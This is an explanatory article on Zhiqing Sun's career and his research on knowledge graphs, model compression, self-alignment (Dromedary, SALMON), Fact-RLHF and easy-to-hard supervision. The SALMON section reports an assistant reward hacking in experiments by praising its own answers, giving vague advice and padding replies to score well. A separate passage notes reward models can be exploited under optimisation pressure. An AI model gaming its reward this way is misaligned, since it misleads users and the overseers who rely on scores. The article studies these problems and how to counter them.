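# Zhiqing Sun: career and research from Peking University to Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI and Meta

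## Education and research before alignment, up to early 2023

Zhiqing Sun, who also goes by Edward Sun, is a machine-learning researcher. Much of his work is on training language models with little human supervision. By mid-2026 he was at Meta, where he described himself as leading research on agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Before that he worked on agents at OpenAI and earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University.

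### Career outline

- February 2019: Sun is at Peking University. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, give that affiliation and add that he did the work while visiting the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. By his own account he holds a B.S. in computer science, with honors, from Peking.
- April 2020: he is at Carnegie Mellon. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *MobileBERT*, also record an internship at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.
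- February 2023: he is at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, the affiliation that Sun and Yang (2023), in *DIFUSCO*, give for both authors. Yang is Yiming Yang, his doctoral adviser.
- June 2024: he joins OpenAI, according to IQ Wiki, an online encyclopedia.
- February 2025: he defends a doctoral thesis on the alignment of language models, as IQ Wiki's *Zhiqing Sun* reports.
- July 2025: he joins Meta's superintelligence lab, also according to IQ Wiki.

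The dates up to 2023 come from the affiliations on his papers, which show where he was when each paper appeared but not when he arrived. He therefore moved from Peking University to Carnegie Mellon sometime between February 2019 and April 2020. The later dates come from IQ Wiki, a weaker source. It dates every milestone to the first of a month, although its own article puts the thesis defence on February 28, so only the months are worth relying on. If the months are right, Sun started at OpenAI more than half a year before he defended his thesis.

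Zhiqing Sun also goes by Edward Sun. He publishes papers as Zhiqing Sun, but appears as Edward Sun, a member of the ChatGPT agent team, in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, is under the name Zhiqing Sun and links to accounts called EdwardSun0909 and Edward-Sun.

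Sun may have worked at Google more than once. The AI researcher Yi Tay's *Mentoring & Leadership* page lists him among the interns and student researchers Tay mentored there. The list is undated, but Tay did not co-write the MobileBERT paper, which suggests a separate project. Yang was a more constant collaborator. Sun's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, still lists the two as coauthors in 2025.

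### Three early papers

RotatE, from Sun's time at Peking, deals with knowledge graphs, which store facts as entries that link two things by a relation, such as "Paris, capital of, France". These graphs always have gaps, and researchers train models to fill in the missing entries from the existing ones. The usual method represents each thing and each relation as a list of numbers and uses a rule to score how well an entry fits. In TransE, a model from the early 2010s, adding the relation's numbers to those of the first thing should give those of the second. This fails for marriage, which holds in both directions. If adding the same numbers takes Alice to Bob and Bob to Alice, those numbers must all be zero, so the model gives Alice and Bob the same numbers.

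Sun and colleagues replaced the shift with a rotation. Their model represents each thing as a list of complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, and a relation rotates each point about the origin by some angle. If Alice is at 2 + i and "is married to" is a half-turn, or multiplication by −1, the half-turn takes Alice to Bob's position at −2 − i. A second half-turn takes Bob back to 2 + i, so the marriage is mutual even though Alice and Bob have separate positions. A quarter-turn suits a one-way relation such as "is the parent of", because two quarter-turns don't lead back to the start. Rotating by the same angle in the opposite direction gives the inverse relation, "is the child of". Angles also add, so the model can combine "mother" and "husband" to get "mother's husband".

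After RotatE was trained on WordNet, a database of relations between words, its angles for "similar to" were all close to zero or a half-turn. The theory predicts this for a symmetric relation, although "similar to" was never labeled as symmetric. On a harder WordNet test without inverse pairs, RotatE placed the right answer in its top ten 57.1% of the time, versus 52% for the best earlier model in the comparison.

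Rotation accounts for only part of the gains. The group also introduced a training method that concentrates on the false entries to which the current model gives the highest scores. When they retrained TransE in the same setting, it scored 0.332 on one large test, close to RotatE's 0.338, on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always comes first. On another test, where symmetric relations matter more, TransE scored 0.735, well below RotatE's 0.797. DistMult, an older model, reached 0.798 on that test even though it cannot represent one-way relations. Sun is the first of the paper's four authors.

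MobileBERT, a more practical project, came out of the Google internship. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was accurate but too large and slow for phones. Other groups had made small versions for particular tasks by adapting the large model to each task and then compressing it. Sun and colleagues wanted one small model that developers could adapt to any task directly. They kept all 24 layers of the larger version of BERT but made each layer much narrower. Deep, thin networks are hard to train from scratch, so the group first trained a large "teacher" whose layers pass on outputs of the same size as the small model's. This let them train the small model to match the teacher layer by layer, copying both its outputs and its attention patterns (how strongly each word draws on the others).

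The resulting model was 4.3 times smaller and 5.5 times faster than the standard BERT, and scored 77.7 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, 0.6 points below BERT. It took 62 milliseconds to process an input on a Pixel 4 phone. Making the small model still took a lot of computing power, since the teacher alone needed 256 of Google's specialised TPU chips. Sun is the first of six authors and Yang the fifth; the other four were at Google Brain.

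DIFUSCO, which Sun wrote with Yang alone, applies diffusion, a method from image generation, to problems such as the travelling salesman problem. The goal in that problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best trip, and practical solvers rely on rules that experts worked out by hand. Sun and Yang instead trained a neural network on solved examples. They wrote each trip as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for every road the trip could use. During training, a program flips digits at random, step by step, until only noise remains, and the network learns to recover the original trip from the damaged string and the map. Given a new map, the network starts from random digits and removes the noise over several rounds. Most image generators of the time added continuous noise rather than flipping digits. Sun and Yang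 tried both, and flipping digits worked clearly better.

DIFUSCO works in rounds, which helps when a map has several equally good trips. A network that scores every road at once and independently cannot represent those alternatives well. The cleaned-up digits may still not form a valid trip, so a separate step builds one from the network's confidence in each road. On maps of 500 cities, DIFUSCO came within 0.46% of the reference solutions, compared with 1.76% for the best earlier neural solver. At 10,000 cities the improvement was much smaller, from 3.19% to 2.58%. These figures compare DIFUSCO only with other neural solvers, and it has to be trained on good solutions from another solver.

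Sun was a student and first author on all three papers, which address quite different problems and are not about alignment. The work was mostly on how to represent a problem and how to train a network on it. In each case the training signal was easy to obtain, whether from recorded facts, a larger model's outputs or solved maps, while developers of chat assistants had no comparable set of correct answers.

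### How developers aligned chat models in early 2023

Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no habit of answering questions. If asked to explain vaccines to a child, a model at this stage may well continue with a list of similar exam questions, because documents often contain such lists.

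OpenAI described the standard remedy in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers that people have written, called demonstrations. This training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of a demonstration. Afterwards the model usually answers when asked a question. But good demonstrations take time to write, and imitating them gives the model little information about which of two reasonable answers is better.

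Comparisons supply that information. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction about people's choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

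If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If A leads by 3 points, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many thousands of requests. People do not need to read each new answer because the reward model does the scoring.

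That substitution has a weakness. A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and it is most reliable on answers like the ones people ranked. Under enough pressure to score well, a chat model can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, for example ones that are long and confident but wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chat model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point:

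training signal = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability at the start)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. A smaller β lets the model move further from the demonstrations, which gives it more room to improve but also more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Software handles most of this process, but people show it what counts as a good answer by writing the demonstrations and making the comparisons. The reward model then extends their choices to new cases. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the human part of the work for InstructGPT. A university group could rarely afford a comparable effort, and it had to repeat part of the work whenever it wanted different behaviour.

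Rankings are also limited by what the people making them can judge, and money does not remove this limit. A contractor can usually tell a polite reply from a rude one, but someone who cannot follow a long mathematical proof may rank a wrong one first because it reads well. The reward model will then learn to prefer proofs that read well.

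## Aligning models with few human labels, 2023

In his first papers on alignment, Sun tried to do without most of those human demonstrations and rankings. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) aligned a chat model called Dromedary with fewer than 300 lines of human writing. By their count, InstructGPT had needed 77,000 annotations. They called the approach self-alignment because the model learns mainly from its own outputs and judgements, guided by a few written principles.

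Eight people wrote the paper, which they presented at the NeurIPS 2023 conference. Sun and Yang were at Carnegie Mellon. Yikang Shen, Zhenfang Chen and David Cox were at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a research centre run jointly by MIT and IBM. Chuang Gan, the last author, belonged to both the lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Qinhong Zhou and Hongxin Zhang also worked. IBM Research's project page, *Dromedary*, lists Cox as IBM's director of the lab. IBM paid for part of the research and provided computing time on AiMOS, a server cluster for its AI hardware centre. Sun and his coauthors also acknowledge an award from Microsoft and a Google PhD fellowship.

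### Dromedary

The group started with LLaMA-65b, a Meta language model with 65 billion parameters that had not been trained as an assistant. The model wrote requests for itself to answer, based on 175 examples that other researchers had written by hand. Another 20 prompts steered it towards questions that a model cannot answer or may well get wrong, such as those that need live information or legal expertise. In total, it wrote about 367,000 requests.

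In the second stage the model answered them. Every prompt began with 16 principles and five worked examples of how to apply them. One principle was that the assistant should admit when it doesn't know something. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant first writes "internal thoughts", noting that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge therefore apply. It then explains the cut-off and names Joe Biden as president at that time. Language models tend to continue a pattern, so when a new request followed the examples, LLaMA wrote thoughts that picked out the relevant principles, and then an answer based on them.

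The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens (word pieces) of every prompt, which left less room for the conversation. So the group fine-tuned LLaMA on just the requests and answers, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. They used the 259,000 pairs that remained after they discarded low-quality answers, and called this third stage principle engraving. The fine-tuned model no longer needed the principles in its prompt, and it did better on alignment tests than the original model with the full prompt.

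The engraved model's answers were often too short, though, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia instead of answering the question. For the last stage, the group wrote a prompt asking for fuller answers, had the engraved model answer the requests again, and trained the original LLaMA on about 359,000 of the longer answers.

Dromedary improved on LLaMA mostly in harmlessness. On a test in which a model picks the better of two answers, LLaMA was right about harmlessness 71% of the time and Dromedary 91%, close to ChatGPT's 95%. Helpfulness rose only from 83% to 85%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false claims, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 53% to 61%. The last stage improved the written answers but lowered the overall score on the two-answer test from 85% to 83%, which the authors called a "verbose tax". That test has only about 200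 pairs, so the drop is around four questions.

An easier way to make a cheap chat model in 2023 was to copy an existing one. Stanford's Alpaca learned from 52,000 answers by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna from about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Copying could work very well. When GPT-4 compared the answers, Dromedary beat Alpaca but lost to Vicuna, and on TruthfulQA Vicuna reached 84% with a fifth of Dromedary's parameters. But Sun's group wanted a method that works from scratch, since a copied model depends indirectly on all the human labels used to train the original, and copying requires a model to copy.

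Anthropic had already replaced some human labels with written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers according to a short list of rules. It produced a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Dromedary's method instead applies the rules before the model answers. Anthropic's method also needs a model that has already gone through RLHF, as Sun and colleagues point out, so it still depends on human rankings. A drawback of Dromedary's method is that all the rules must fit into the prompt. Anthropic's can apply one rule at a time, and its list for the chatbot Claude had at least 58.

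Sun and his coauthors brainstormed the 16 principles themselves, and those few sentences shaped more than 250,000 training answers. They describe the list as exploratory and want ethicists and a wider range of communities to help write such rules. They did not test the effect of adding or removing individual principles, leaving that for later, so it is unclear which ones mattered. Dromedary sometimes broke its own rules by making up information, and the researchers warn readers not to treat the method as a definitive guardrail.

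### SALMON

Dromedary learned only by imitating answers, with no reward model to compare them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, added one. The same eight people wrote this paper, which appeared at the ICLR 2024 conference, and Sun did the work as an intern at the MIT-IBM lab. An ordinary reward model scores every answer by one fixed standard. Theirs also reads a list of principles and scores the answer by those:

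ordinary reward model: score(request, answer)

SALMON's reward model: score(request, answer, principles)

To train it, the group needed examples in which the better answer depends on the principles. They took about 9,800 requests and had a self-aligned model write two answers to each. The same model compared the two answers on one principle at a time, and the group recorded how strongly it favoured one. They repeated each comparison with the answers swapped, because the order of the answers can affect a model's preference. For each training example, they drew a few principles at random and reversed some. They then used the principle with the largest gap between the two answers to label one as better.

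The authors illustrate this with three principles and two answers:

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A ahead by 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | B ahead by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A ahead by 1 |

With the original principles, the ethical one has the largest gap, so B is the better answer. If that principle is reversed, so that the assistant should avoid content that is free of offensive or harmful material, the 2-point gap favours A instead, and the reward model learns to score A higher. Because the answers are the same in both cases, a reward model that learned only which answers are good in general would get one case wrong, so the model has to take account of the principles. Although nobody wants an assistant to follow the reversed rule, the group included such rules for variety and found that they helped the reward model handle prohibitions.

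Prohibitions are useful against reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering well. In early experiments, the assistant hacked its reward by giving general advice instead of a concrete solution, praising its own answers, and adding unnecessary teaching, such as extra examples after a solved maths problem. Anthropic and Meta had countered reward hacking by collecting fresh human rankings every week. Sun's group instead wrote one new principle against each behaviour and added it to the reward model's list, without collecting new rankings or retraining the reward model.

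They tested the remedy on pairs of answers that people had already ranked, after inserting a sentence of self-praise to mislead the reward model. With ordinary principles about helpfulness, the reward model's ranking matched the human one only 17.3% of the time. With principles such as one against commenting on one's own response, agreement rose to 89.8%. Agreement was 69.8% on the same kind of pairs without the self-praise, so some of that success probably comes from spotting the inserted sentence rather than from judging the answers. The remedy also works only for tricks that somebody has noticed, and the researchers found these three by reading the outputs.

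The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, started from Meta's LLaMA-2-70b and used six worked examples and 31 principles, 17 for writing answers and 14 for the reward model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, it scored 7.4, against 7.9 for ChatGPT. Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2 scored 6.9 after training on more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Dromedary-2 had already matched that score through imitation alone, before the reward model was used. On AlpacaEval, another test judged by GPT-4, Meta's model scored higher, with 92.7% to Dromedary-2's 88.3%.

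Answer length may explain part of the gain on MT-Bench. SALMON adds a bonus for longer answers to general questions. It observes that both users and well-aligned chat models tend to prefer long answers, and leaves human evaluation to later work.

Changing the principles changed the assistant only slightly. In a separate experiment, the group trained LLaMA-2 with principles about harmlessness only. Its harmlessness score rose from 91% to 93%, while its helpfulness score fell from 90% to 86%. Each category had about 50 questions, so those shifts amount to one or two questions.

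A common objection to self-alignment is that a model which judges its own answers may repeat its own errors, and some of the SALMON results support this. When asked directly which of two answers was more harmless, the self-aligned model agreed with people 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The finished reward model, with principles about safety, reached 71.2%, but most of that improvement seems to come from human labels. Sun and colleagues list Dromedary-2 as using no preference annotations, yet they first trained its reward model on 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic and on a second public dataset. After that step, before any training on principles, it already scored 70.3%. The test pairs come from the same Anthropic collection, which must have helped. SALMON therefore avoids the cost of collecting new human rankings, but the results don't show that a model can be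 aligned this way without existing ones.

Sun and his co-authors acknowledge that Dromedary-2 still invents facts and makes reasoning errors, perhaps because its reward model started from a model with the same weaknesses. They add that principles can conflict, and that drawing three at random for most requests ignores that different tasks need different principles. To reduce invented facts, they suggest connecting the reward model to an outside source of information.

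### Fact-RLHF

Sun had just tried a version of that idea on models that answer questions about images, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The team was larger, with twelve authors from seven institutions. Sun, Sheng Shen and Shengcao Cao shared first authorship and were listed in that order after rolling dice. Yikang Shen and Gan also took part, Gan as one of several joint advisers.

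They started with LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to the Vicuna chat model. LLaVA often described things that were not in the picture. In one test, a user asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photo showed only a parked motorcycle. LLaVA replied that the rider was a woman.

The team paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. They told the workers to prefer the answer with fewer invented details and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. The reward model trained on these choices was weak because it started as a copy of the chat model and was just as poor at interpreting images. When both models misread an image in the same way, the reward model could not detect the mistake, so the problem of self-judgement recurred even though the rankings came from people.

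The team's solution, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model captions to check the answer against, along with the image and the question. Many of the training images came from COCO, a public collection with five captions for each picture. If the captions mention a motorcycle parked by the road but no rider, the reward model can compare the texts and detect that an answer about the rider's gender conflicts with them. The chat model is trained to answer without the captions, so it doesn't need them after training. Fact-RLHF also deducts points for wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and for length, since longer answers tended to contain more made-up details.

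They named the trained model LLaVA-RLHF. Its answer to the question about the motorcycle was that the image showed only a parked vehicle and did not give enough information. To measure such errors more widely, the team wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions chosen because an earlier LLaVA model had invented details when answering them. GPT-4 grades the answers using a human-written reference answer. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 1.3. Better fine-tuning data raised the score to 1.8, ordinary RLHF did not raise it further, and Fact-RLHF brought it to 2.1.

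Ordinary RLHF did raise the score on a test of general answer quality from 86.3 to 93.4, but the authors conclude that it had taught the model to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the deductions for wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues also note that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and that the training can make small models slightly less capable. On a broad multiple-choice test, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.1% to 51.4%, while the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 57.5% to 60.1%. Of the three projects, this one relied most openly on human labels. It saved money by reusing captions and answers that people had written for other purposes.

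### Later work on self-training

The MIT-IBM lab continued to work on models that correct themselves. MIT EECS's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) describes a method from the lab that helps a model steer its own responses towards safer ones. Outside the lab, *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on self-improving alignment from a Model Spec (a document that sets out how a model should behave), cites Sun's Dromedary and SALMON papers.

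## Supervising hard tasks through easy ones, 2024 to early 2025

Sun's 2023 papers reduced how much human judgement alignment needs, but mostly on requests whose answers people could have judged themselves. In March 2024 he turned to tasks too hard for people to judge, where human ability limits what a model can learn from demonstrations and rankings. To let a model keep improving beyond that limit, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that people supervise only easy tasks and that a reward model trained on those tasks judge the hard ones. They use the term easy-to-hard generalization for a system doing well on hard tasks when people have supervised it only on easy ones.

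The paper has seven authors and appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Yang, Yikang Shen and Gan had all worked with Sun on Dromedary and SALMON. Sun's other co-authors were Longhui Yu, Weiyang Liu and Sean Welleck.

### Judging and solving

The proposal relies on the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do. Somewhat similarly, a student may notice that one line of a written maths solution doesn't follow from the line before, even if the student couldn't have solved the problem. A reward model trained on easy problems might likewise detect a false step in a solution to a hard problem, even if a model trained to solve the same easy problems cannot solve the hard one.

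A few months earlier, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had taken another approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They expected that people would be able to supervise superhuman models only weakly, so they imitated this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a much stronger model on the small model's labels, which were often wrong, and the stronger model still did better than its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after learning from a supervisor of about GPT-2's ability, provided that the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers.

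OpenAI's weak supervisor labelled the same tasks that the strong model had to learn, but made mistakes. Sun's group instead assumed that labels were correct but available only for easier tasks. *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, from AI Safety Camp, treats easy-to-hard generalization as a special case of OpenAI's problem. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by one of the OpenAI paper's authors, describes a similar goal. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The post suggests training a large model to answer truthfully on questions that people can check, in the hope that it will also be truthful on those they can't.

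The risks differ, though. The AI Safety Camp review warns that more powerful models may be better at imitation and so reproduce a weak supervisor's errors. Correct labels avoid that problem, but a reward model trained only on easy problems may score hard ones wrongly, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit those errors.

### The experiment

Sun and his coauthors used MATH, a collection of school competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained the models only on solutions and labels for easy problems, and tested them mainly on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from all five levels. The hard problems have known answers, but the group simulated a lack of human supervision by keeping those answers out of training and using them to grade the results.

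The model that wrote the solutions, or solver, was Llemma, an open model for mathematics, in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The group trained two kinds of reward model to judge its work. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) estimates for each step how likely it is to be correct, and the group usually multiplied these estimates:

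score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77. A single bad step at 0.10 would lower the score to 0.08.

The step labels came from two sources. People had marked individual steps as right or wrong in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, while software had worked out the Math-Shepherd labels from the known final answers. The group used Math-Shepherd with MetaMath, a set of maths problems and solutions that Yu and Liu had helped create.

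They also trained a reward model on both kinds of data and compared all three models at 7 billion parameters. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong cases, so guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The process model was much better than the outcome model at judging steps, but only slightly better at choosing solutions to hard problems. The combined model was clearly the best at choosing solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the outcome model also partly learns to check steps, because recognising a faulty step is simpler than working out the answer. Its judgments agreed more with the process model's than with the correct final answers, even though it was trained only on final answers.

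### Choosing among many solutions

A reward model can help without changing the solver. In re-ranking, the solver generates many solutions to a problem, and the reward model's scores help pick an answer. Without a reward model, the usual method is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Best-of-N takes the answer of the highest-scoring solution. Weighted voting, which worked best in these experiments, adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and takes the answer with the highest total.

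In one of the paper's examples, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the task is to find the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. The robot covers 400 metres an hour, so the answer is 10 metres. But the most common answer was 36, with 139 votes to 99, because many solutions divided 90 by 2.5, mixing up seconds and hours. The combined reward model gave most of those solutions very low scores. Solutions with the answer 36 scored 11.3 in total, and those with the answer 10 scored 23.7, so weighted voting chose the right answer.

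With 1,024 solutions per problem, re-ranking brought the 34-billion-parameter solver to 52.5% on MATH500. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and his co-authors concluded that reward models generalise from easy to hard problems better than solvers do. Even a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the 34-billion-parameter solver's answers, an encouraging result for supervising stronger models with weaker ones.

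Re-ranking can choose only from the solutions the solver generates, and on many level 5 problems the solver never produced a correct one, however many attempts it had. Re-ranking helped most in algebra and precalculus and least in counting and probability.

The group repeated the test on programming problems from the APPS collection. The solver was Code Llama, Meta's model for code, and both it and an outcome reward model were trained only on introductory problems. The test had 300 harder problems at the level of job interviews and 100 from competitions. With one answer per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 18 interview problems and one competition problem. When the reward model chose among 16 programs, the totals rose to 32 and 3. A version of the solver trained on all difficulty levels, with only one answer per problem, solved 15 and 2.

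Even so, most of the hard programming problems remained unsolved. The 16 attempts included a correct program for about 55 of the interview problems, so the reward model still failed to select many of the correct programs.

### Training on the reward model's scores

Re-ranking takes a lot of compute because the solver has to write many solutions to each problem. The group also used the reward model to train the solver by reinforcement learning, so that it gave only one answer per problem. They tried several algorithms, including PPO and DPO. PPO, which developers commonly use for RLHF, adjusts the solver as it writes new solutions. DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse solutions.

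The best 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on MATH500. The previous best result from reinforcement learning at that size was 33.0%, or five fewer problems, by a model trained on all five difficulty levels.

The percentages in the paper fit a test of 238 easy and 262 hard problems, which gives these counts for the solvers trained on MetaMath:

| Training after fine-tuning on easy problems | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Overall |
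|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, checking final answers only | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
| DPO on easy problems, with process reward model | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| PPO on all problems, with process reward model | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| PPO on all problems, with final answers known for all | 121 | 35 | 31.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%, or 23 more problems. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more out of 262, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement behind the 34.0% therefore came from easy problems, the kind for which the solver already had supervision.

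The table also gives little evidence that training on hard problems helped. DPO reached the same result with easy problems alone, and adding hard problems to its training reduced the number of them it solved from 42 to 28. It is also unclear whether a lack of supervision held the solver back. PPO solved fewer hard problems when given their correct final answers than when using the process reward model. Fine-tuning on example solutions from all five levels gave 13.7% on hard problems, slightly less than fine-tuning on the easy levels alone. A model of this size may have been too weak to solve most of them.

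With OpenAI's human step labels, the gain was larger but followed the same pattern. The solver went from 67 to 108 easy problems solved and from 32 to 39 hard ones, for an overall score of 29.4%. The 34.0% came from the dataset with automatic step labels, so it does not measure what human step labels can achieve. Some of the change was in style. In one example from the paper, the solver had to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before PPO, it did not convert feet to inches and answered 6 instead of 864. After PPO, it gave the same wrong answer in shorter sentences, most of them beginning with "So".

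The evidence for easy-to-hard generalization is therefore stronger for re-ranking than for reinforcement learning. In re-ranking, a reward model trained only on easy problems helped most on the hard ones, as the premise predicts. Reinforcement learning was meant to pass that ability on to the solver but did so only slightly.

Peter Hase and three colleagues were more optimistic about solvers in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, with questions ranging from third-grade science to college subjects. They called the generalization "surprisingly strong" and found that easy training data can be the better choice even when only hard questions matter, because hard data is usually noisier and costs more to collect. The fine-tuning results from Sun's group are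 consistent with this, since training on easy solutions did no harm on hard problems. But a science question often tests knowledge a model already has, while a hard MATH problem requires a series of steps that are all correct.

Both studies used questions that people can answer. Llemma's developers had trained it on a large amount of mathematical writing, some of it presumably well above level 3, so only the later stages of its training restricted human supervision to easy problems. Sun and his coauthors acknowledge that they tested particular model sizes and datasets, and that their findings may be specific to reasoning tasks. They also warn that systems that can work beyond human supervision raise concerns about transparency, accountability and misuse.

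### Lean-STaR and compute-optimal inference

Sun's Hugging Face page lists two more papers on mathematical reasoning from the summer of 2024. One is *Lean-STaR*, written with Haohan Lin, Yang and Welleck, about proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no reward model is needed to estimate whether a proof is correct. Models usually learn to write such proofs from finished examples, which leave out the thinking behind each step. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short thought in plain English that could have led to each step of existing proofs. They trained a model to write a thought before every step, let it attempt more theorems, and trained it again on the proofs that Lean accepted. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the model proved 46.3% of the theorems within 64 attempts, compared with 43.4% for the base model. Lean's checks are as reliable for hard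 theorems as for easy ones, but they work only for problems that someone has translated into Lean.

*An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Inference for Problem-Solving with Language Models* examines how much computation re-ranking requires. With a fixed amount of computation per question, a developer can use a large model for a few attempts or a small one for many. Sun and his coauthors compared these options across several ways of choosing an answer. They also introduced a search method that scores unfinished solutions with a process reward model and devotes more attempts to continuing the promising ones. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma roughly matched the 34-billion-parameter version on MATH500 using about half the computation. The accuracy of voting alone levelled off as the number of attempts grew.

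### Reasoning models after 2024

The MATH scores are now only of historical interest. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored 97.3% on MATH500, less than a year after Sun's group reported 52.5%. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that reason at length before answering, singles out R1 and OpenAI's o1 for their abilities in complex fields.

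DeepSeek achieved this without a process reward model. Its researchers had tried one and reported that it was hard to define a single step, to tell whether a step was right, and to stop the solver from exploiting the reward model. For maths, they instead rewarded R1 for correct final answers. This worked because the hard problems in their training data had known answers, which Sun's group had assumed would be missing. R1 therefore showed that a model can learn hard maths of this kind without a process reward model, but it did not show how to train a model on tasks where nobody can check the answer.

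### The thesis and its funding

Sun's doctoral thesis, which brought this work together, is *Scalable Alignment of Large Language Models Towards Truth-Seeking, Complex Reasoning, and Human Values*. Carnegie Mellon University's *2025 main commencement program* (2025) lists it with Yang as the adviser and includes Sun among the students the university expected to graduate in May or August 2025. The program gives no date for the defence, so IQ Wiki remains the only source for February 28. That date is compatible with the program, and the CMU Data Science Club's *Inside Deep Research*, an undated notice for a talk Sun gave while at OpenAI, describes him as a recent PhD graduate.

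According to IQ Wiki, the thesis covers Fact-RLHF, Lean-STaR, easy-to-hard generalization, self-alignment and reward models that follow instructions. These topics fit the three aims in its title: truth-seeking (Fact-RLHF), complex reasoning (the maths papers) and human values (Dromedary and SALMON).

Sun and his coauthors on the easy-to-hard paper acknowledge a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI and support from Microsoft's Accelerate Foundation Models Research programme. Sun again thanks Google for his PhD fellowship, and Welleck thanks the US National Science Foundation and the non-profit Convergent Research. OpenAI's superalignment team had produced the weak-to-strong paper, so the company was funding outside work on a problem its own researchers were studying. If IQ Wiki's dates are right, Sun joined OpenAI about three months after the easy-to-hard paper first appeared.

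## Building agents at OpenAI and Meta, 2024 to 2026

On February 2, 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists two research leads, Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun. Sun was still a doctoral student then, if IQ Wiki's date for his thesis defence is right.

### Roles at OpenAI

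The evidence for Sun's other projects is weaker. The main evidence for his work on ChatGPT agent is an interview he gave to Sequoia Capital in July 2025 with Fulford and their colleague Casey Chu. His own biography also lists the Computer-Using Agent, a model that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the first of which IQ Wiki also mentions. The Computer-Using Agent was probably not his main project, since in the interview Chu speaks for the team that built it, while Fulford and Sun speak for the deep research team.

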